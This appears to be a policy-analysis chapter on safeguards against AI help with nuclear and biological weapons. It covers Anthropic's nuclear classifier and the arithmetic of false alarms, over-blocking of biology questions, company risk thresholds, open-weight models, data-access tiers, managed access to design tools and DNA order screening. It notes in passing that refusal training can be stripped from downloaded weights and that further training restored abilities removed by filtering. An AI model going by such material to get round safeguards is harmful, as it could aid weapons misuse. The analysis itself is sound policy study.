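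Real conversations were more varied. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of its traffic when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together, and with that context it correctly identified these as harmless. For example, a question about a country's uranium stockpile might look suspicious until it is read alongside five questions about ceasefire talks.

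The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This blind test was useful, but it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a real attempt at misuse. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but its announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate for that traffic.

Outsiders can't examine the indicators, for good reason, since a public list could help people avoid detection and might reveal what the government considers most sensitive. But the NNSA both wrote the indicators and checked the test results, so if it misjudged which questions are dangerous, the error could affect both. The public description does not mention enrichment, so a student cannot tell whether a question about it would count as nuclear energy or weapons development. Independent reviewers with security clearances could check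 the list without publishing it.

The test measured how well the classifier recognises worrying questions, not whether a model could give useful answers to them. It therefore also leaves open whether chatbots have any real nuclear capability, which sceptics such as Khlaaf doubt.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

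### False alarms when misuse is rare

As in the search for secret weapons laboratories, even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms, because most people who ask about nuclear physics or viruses have no interest in weapons. In a hypothetical example, a service handles a million conversations about nuclear subjects in a month, and 100 of them are attempts at misuse. The classifier detects 95 percent of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless conversations, so it raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones.

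In general, if a share p of conversations is harmful, the classifier detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

**share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 95 | About 100 | 49 percent |

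Improving detection from 95 to 100 percent would find only five more attempts and would barely change the last column. Reducing false positives would help reviewers much more. If each alarm takes five minutes to read, the alarms in the first row would take about 840 hours a month, enough work for five full-time employees, while those in the last row would take about 16 hours.

A second check can help, as it did with the Middle East conversations. Suppose it dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms in the first row and mistakenly dismisses 5 percent of the real ones. About 500 false alarms and 90 real ones remain, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9 to 15 percent, but the system now misses ten attempts instead of five.

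How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what happens after an alarm. In the first row, 105 harmless conversations trigger an alarm for every real attempt. If the only consequence is that a weaker model answers, that many false alarms may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe. Suspending 105 innocent customers or reporting them to the police would be very hard to justify.

### Blocked biology questions

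When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many false alarms from its classifiers, which blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. People could therefore use the new model immediately for other work, such as programming or forecasting an electricity company's fuel purchases, but those who wanted help with biology mostly had to rely on the less capable one.

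Some users of Claude Fable 5 reported that harmless requests triggered its biology safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

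The figure doesn't measure the new classifier's accuracy, because some of the original fallbacks were correct and some of the remaining ones will be mistakes. It also doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate comparable to the nuclear classifier's.

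Ordinary health questions and school biology should now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A detergent manufacturer looking for a better enzyme could well be affected too, since enzyme design is a kind of molecular design.

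This problem is hard to avoid because beneficial research can look dangerous. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that reads only the request may be unable to tell drug developers from someone who copies their language.

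Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Checking who the customer is as well as what they ask makes sense here, but it favours people whose employer can vouch for them. A student or a very small company may find it harder to qualify.

Nuclear engineers face the same risk in principle. Anthropic warned that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. However, it introduced the nuclear classifier as an experimental way to monitor some conversations, so a student whose question triggered a false alarm might lose some privacy but still receive an answer.

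### How companies group the risks

These differences also appear in the frameworks that AI companies publish to explain which capabilities would require stronger protection.

| Company and framework | Treatment of nuclear and biological risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, none for nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Tracks biological and chemical capabilities; studies nuclear and radiological ones separately |
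| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Treats all CBRN risks as one category |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Treats CBRN as one area of misuse |

OpenAI and Anthropic both used to group all CBRN risks together. OpenAI separated them in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made biological and chemical capabilities a "Tracked Category", one of three areas on which the company focuses its work on severe harm, and made nuclear and radiological risks a "Research Category". OpenAI said Research Categories could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still working on threat models and tests for them.

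OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, puts the risks back into a single CBRN category for legal reasons. It exists to meet obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, both of which group CBRN weapons together. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, so the single category doesn't mean that the company has changed its mind about nuclear risk.

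Anthropic's policy still had a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The company revised the policy four more times by July, and its summaries of those changes mention no nuclear threshold. Anthropic's reasoning may resemble the Frontier Model Forum's view that a lack of material, more than a lack of knowledge, stops would-be nuclear attackers.

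*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an outside summary of Google DeepMind's framework, lists CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as areas of misuse. Google DeepMind (2025), on a page it later revised, says it added "Tracked Capability Levels" to the framework in certain areas in April 2026.

Separate thresholds for each kind of weapon fit the evidence better than a single one, because an AI model can be much more useful for one kind than for another. Having no nuclear threshold is harder to defend, because the argument that weapons material is hard to obtain is much weaker for a government that already has an enrichment plant.

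An AI company can have safeguards for a risk without setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic does with its nuclear classifier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to keeping classifiers, access controls and security measures for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy contains no such commitment for nuclear weapons, so the company could withdraw its nuclear classifier without breaking the policy.

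Even the written commitments are mostly voluntary in the United States. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress had passed no law giving the government broad powers over AI, and it described the industry's own frameworks as self-governance.

### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. Under the February 2026 policy, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

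Anthropic revised the second threshold in May, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version counts only models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" at the level of leading specialists. He argued that the new threshold was strictly harder to meet than the old one, and that Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

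In June, within weeks of the change, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to the February wording of CB-2, although the old threshold also required the potential for enormous damage. The revision may therefore have affected the result.

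Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again treats the model as having reached CB-1 and judges, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from an exercise in which people used the model to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

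No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. It therefore saved people a lot of time without giving them a plan that was likely to work. Both findings depend on judgement, since the time saved is an estimate and nobody repeated the work without AI.

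Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it. Without a figure set in advance, each model can be slightly better than the last and still fall short. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden improvement. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a fixed score could mislead if the company's tests missed the most important skill. Anthropic argues in its policy that it cannot yet specify such tests in detail.

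A decision that Fable had reached CB-2 might change fairly little for public users, because the classifiers already block much dual-use research. It would matter more for the security of the weights and for customers with fewer safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic's policy recommends protection strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

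### Models that users run themselves

All of these safeguards depend on the provider controlling the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the provider's classifiers, account checks or reviewers. The person running the model can add a classifier, but nobody can make them keep it on. Refusal training does come with the weights, but users can remove it, as the nuclear security specialists Lackner and Kara warned.

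Testing before release is still useful, because the results can lead a developer not to publish the weights. After publication, the developer cannot switch a dangerous model to a weaker one, as Anthropic does with Fable, or correct a safeguard in copies people have already saved.

Downloadable models limit the value of safeguards on a closed service, just as they limit the value of export controls. If the closed model is well ahead of downloadable ones, its safeguards can delay misuse until those models catch up, but otherwise they mostly inconvenience honest customers.

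Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a fair argument against expecting one company to make the whole industry safe, but a much weaker one against running a classifier, which a company can do without pausing. Developers who intend to publish their weights have to build any lasting protection into the model itself, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

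## Safeguards on data, specialist tools and DNA orders

A developer can leave dangerous material out of its training data, but that achieves little if others can download the same material and train on it. More is available to download in biology, where researchers publish much of what they measure, than in the nuclear field, where most data about producing nuclear material are secret or private.

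### Secret nuclear data and public biological data

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about producing enriched uranium is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. By contrast, biology journals and funders commonly expect researchers to put sequences and structures in public databases.

He and Degtyarev's main policy proposal is that governments control the data used to train and test AI systems for nuclear production, including peaceful production, and the infrastructure those systems run on. This would start with national export controls, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group could coordinate with help from an industry advisory board. They think governments should not try to control AI algorithms, because these are open-source, available worldwide and "essentially impossible to monitor and regulate".

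The part about data is convincing for enrichment, because few organisations have records from a working plant and export law already treats much of that information as controlled technology. Officials would mostly have to handle a training dataset as they would handle engineering notes. The part about infrastructure is weaker, because its list includes fast broadband and cloud storage as well as AI chips and supercomputers, and nobody could usefully monitor broadband purchases.

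The proposal also doesn't address trained models, which are neither data nor algorithms because their weights hold some of what they learned from the data. A company that trained a model on secret plant records and sent the weights abroad could reveal part of what the records contain without sending the records themselves. A sensible version of the proposal would control those weights as strictly as the records.

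He and Degtyarev say their solutions also apply to biological weapons material. The infrastructure controls work poorly for biology, since a university can train a useful protein model on a few processors. Data controls come too late for the public databases, which people around the world have already copied. They could still work for unpublished data, particularly the results of experiments that are expensive to repeat.

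### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on dual-use pathogen data. It sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to how much the data would probably help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | Broad class of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
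| BDL-1 | General data on viruses | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | More sensitive data on animal viruses | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | More sensitive data on human viruses | Approval for a particular use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

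In a secure environment, researchers run their programs where the data is stored, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of any model they trained there, which would address the gap in He and Degtyarev's proposal. Existing environments have not handled large-scale AI training and would need much more computing power, which would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

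An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal against it. These protections respond to problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

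Bloomfield and colleagues also criticise older research rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because such a vague test can lead to inconsistent answers. But they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They describe the levels as preliminary and leave much of the hardest work to the board, which they expect to replace the general wording with specific types and quantities of data.

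More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea of data controls, though not these five levels, at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. One bill in Congress that the Congressional Research Service describes would set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI, which is a different aim from restricting them. The two aims could be compatible, since Bloomfield and colleagues expect their scheme to make data more consistent too.

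Critics can object that the scheme doesn't restrict existing public data. Its levels rest on the assumption that sequences alone reveal fairly little, and that experiments showing what a virus does are more useful for training. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make relevant predictions from sequences alone. If models keep getting better at this, controls on new experiments will matter less because public databases will be more useful.

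The other main objection is that restrictions slow honest research, especially in an outbreak, when laboratories need to share results within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is probably right, although nobody could take the data back afterwards. They also argue that if the most sensitive data are secure, developers can publish more of their models with less worry about what others will add to them, which should appeal to supporters of open science.

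### Filtering training data

Some developers already filter their training data. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the data for their protein model, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers excluded a large group of viruses from the data for their genome model, with a similar effect. Filtering can therefore weaken a particular ability while leaving a model useful for other work.

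The effect of filtering training data may not last once a model's weights are public. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and it improved on related tests. This is early evidence from one model, and it covers only computer predictions, not laboratory work. Still, it suggests that a filter on a downloadable model lasts only as long as access to the missing data is controlled. A company that keeps its weights private can control further training, so its filter should last longer.

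Filtering also makes models less useful to vaccine researchers, who need models that work well on viruses. A developer could keep an unfiltered version for approved users, but would then have to secure two models and decide who qualifies for the unfiltered one.

The case for filtering nuclear material out of training data is harder to assess, because this evidence comes only from biological models. Government secrecy should already keep most plant records out of the public text that general-purpose models learn from. Much of what remains is ordinary physics and engineering, which students and reactor designers also need. Removing a few especially sensitive documents might be worthwhile, but removing all nuclear science would do a lot of damage for an uncertain benefit.

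### Managed access to biological design tools

A developer can also limit who uses a finished tool. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that access should depend on both the tool's risk and how the developer provides it. A user might download the whole model or send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a copy that stays on the developer's computers.

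| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

API users face lighter checks because the developer can monitor their use and revoke their access. At level 2, someone requesting the full model might only need to give a work email address and show an affiliation with a suitable institution. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call, look at identity documents or check the person's publications. Level 4 adds evidence of the project, such as a grant or a colleague's confirmation of the plans.

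A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone do harm. The level can be higher if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike those in nature, or is useful across many kinds of organism. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would normally be at level 1, so a detergent manufacturer could download it without giving a reason. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

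They also admit that there is no established way to assign the levels. A good assessment needs people who understand both weapons programmes and biology, and many university groups have no one who does. This is a serious weakness because every later decision depends on the level. A developer who wants many users also has a reason to choose a low level.

Some companies already restrict access to specialist tools. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3 online but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. This protects a commercial product as well as the public, which may be why the company is willing to maintain it.

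Carter and Butchello point out that a hosted tool can reach more people than a download, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install it. A biologist at a poorly equipped university may get more from a well-designed website than from a file the university cannot run.

Finding someone to maintain the website for a managed-access tool is a problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, welcomes the framework but warns that it gives university scientists the wrong incentives. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open-source software, and most would give little credit for a tool with restricted access. Hosting also costs money for years after the original grant ends. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. This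 would reduce hosting costs but would not improve developers' chances of promotion, so funders might do better to make managed access a condition of some grants.

Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that identity checks could exclude scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, especially in the Global South. They wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to judge the evidence.

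Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would still rely more on checking users. They argue that filters on what a tool may produce are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose three tiers of "know your customer" checks, inspired by banks' rules against money laundering. Filters and user checks can work together, since even a verified scientist can break a provider's rules, as some of Anthropic's customers did.

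### Access rules for nuclear software

Nuclear engineers have worked under managed access for decades. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has distributed programs for radiation and reactor calculations since the 1960s. Applicants generally register as individuals, explain why they want a program and go through an export-control check. Their licences do not allow them to share copies with colleagues. Foreign users may also need permission from the Energy Department under Part 810.

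These conditions resemble Carter and Butchello's upper levels, but access depends more on nationality and destination in the nuclear system and mainly on a person's institution and project in the biological framework. The nuclear checks also apply to much ordinary work, such as designing shielding for a hospital's X-ray room. Researchers put up with the paperwork because the programs are valuable and well tested.

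The comparison with nuclear software only partly supports managed access for biological tools. Government laboratories wrote many of the important nuclear programs, so one centre could distribute them on consistent terms. Biological tools come from universities and start-ups in many countries, and a scientist who dislikes one developer's conditions can often find another tool. A shared platform would make the distribution of biological tools more like that of nuclear programs. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for new platforms where none exist.

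### Why suppliers screen DNA orders

A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. The company can check both the order and the customer's identity. Most orders are for ordinary research, but if one raises concern, the company can ask about the project before deciding whether to fill it. These checks work whether the customer got the design from an AI model, a textbook or their own research.

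Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software for gene synthesis companies in the mid-2000s, and an industry group later adopted a common procedure.

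Under a framework the US government issued in April 2024, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. In an executive order of May 5, 2025, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official notice, promised an update when the new version was ready. The new version came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

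The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rules would apply mainly to the DNA companies rather than the AI companies, but the DNA companies had a reason to support them, since a responsible supplier pays for checks that a competitor might skip.

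The November policy is stricter than the 2024 framework in several ways. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

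Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

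The policy binds only people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding, and a later administration could change it without asking Congress. NTI wants lawmakers to combine two existing bipartisan bills into one law covering every supplier in the US market. Its argument is strong because the government has already designed the system and the supplier's checks have the same purpose whoever is paying for the DNA.

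American rules could influence practice abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Shared technical standards would let a supplier use one system for customers in all these places.

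The November policy places no duties directly on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. That is reasonable for a policy about physical orders, but it means DNA screening cannot replace safeguards on the tools themselves. The closest equivalent for enrichment is control over specialised equipment, which also applies at the point where a calculation is turned into something physical.

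### The July 2026 research policy

Another US policy applies earlier, when a scientist proposes an experiment. The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and restricts "international research of concern". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that this term means certain work with foreign researchers in countries or organisations that the government regards as a concern. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

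Scientists must keep checking whether their work falls into either category. A government board will review proposals that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research and advise the agency that would fund them. The policy does not currently cover privately funded work, but a working group will consider whether it should.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences mostly does not restrict purely computational work, but the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Monitoring is a fairly weak measure, but a funding ban on computational design would be hard to define and could stop a lot of vaccine research.

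The policy's broad test has drawn criticism. Judging research by its risk can catch dangers that nobody has listed, but a list is easier to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) said the policy defined several categories so broadly that it would hold back work on infectious diseases. A cautious university might well cancel a useful project because it could not tell whether the policy covered it.

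Control through research funding has no close nuclear equivalent. The US government controls sensitive enrichment research mainly through secrecy, licences and the small number of places that can do it. A biologist can often start a project with equipment the university already owns, so the funding decision may be the government's best early opportunity to intervene.

### Which safeguards work in both fields

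If the BDL scheme and the managed-access framework were both in force, the biological safeguards would affect some projects more than others. For example, a university group that wants an enzyme for cold-water detergent would use unrestricted data and a low-risk tool. It would order DNA from an approved supplier, which would check the order and the customer as usual, and the research policy would not hinder the work. A group developing a vaccine might need to get approval to use some data, document its reason for using a powerful tool, and talk to its DNA supplier.

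The vaccine group's checks would also overlap, since the data provider, the tool developer and the DNA supplier would each want to know who the researchers were. A scientist at a little-known institution could have to prove their identity and affiliation three times. Governments could reduce that burden by creating a shared credential for both, leaving each provider to judge the particular request. A similar credential might be useful for nuclear software, although permission in one field should not count as permission in the other.

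The table below lists the main safeguards that governments, companies and researchers use or have proposed. "Both" means that a safeguard can help in both fields, though not necessarily equally.

| Safeguard | Field | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for listed equipment and related software | Both, through separate lists | Rarely cover general-purpose software |
| Catch-all export controls | Both | Depend on what the exporter or the government knows |
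| Controls on model weights | Both | Cannot recall published weights |
| Controls on advanced chips | Both | Do little about small models |
| Legal protection for AI safety testing | Both | Current proposals leave out the Energy Department |
| Common guidance under Resolution 1540 | Both | Would not cover governments' own weapons programmes |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Both, with separate rules for each subject | Work best when the provider runs the model |
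| Customer checks for AI services | Both | Favour people with established employers |
| Filtering of training data | Both in principle | Evidence on durability comes from biology |
| Controls on unpublished technical data | Both | Come too late for public databases |
| Managed access to specialist tools | Both, through separate systems | Many small developers lack staff and money |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear only | Track material, not calculations |
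| Stronger security at nuclear sites | Nuclear only | Does not stop a state that makes its own material |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Biology only | Cover only new data |
| DNA order screening | Biology only | The US policy binds only recipients of federal funding |
| July 2026 research policy | Biology only | Leaves most purely computational work alone |
| Scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention | Biology only | Could advise governments but not inspect them |
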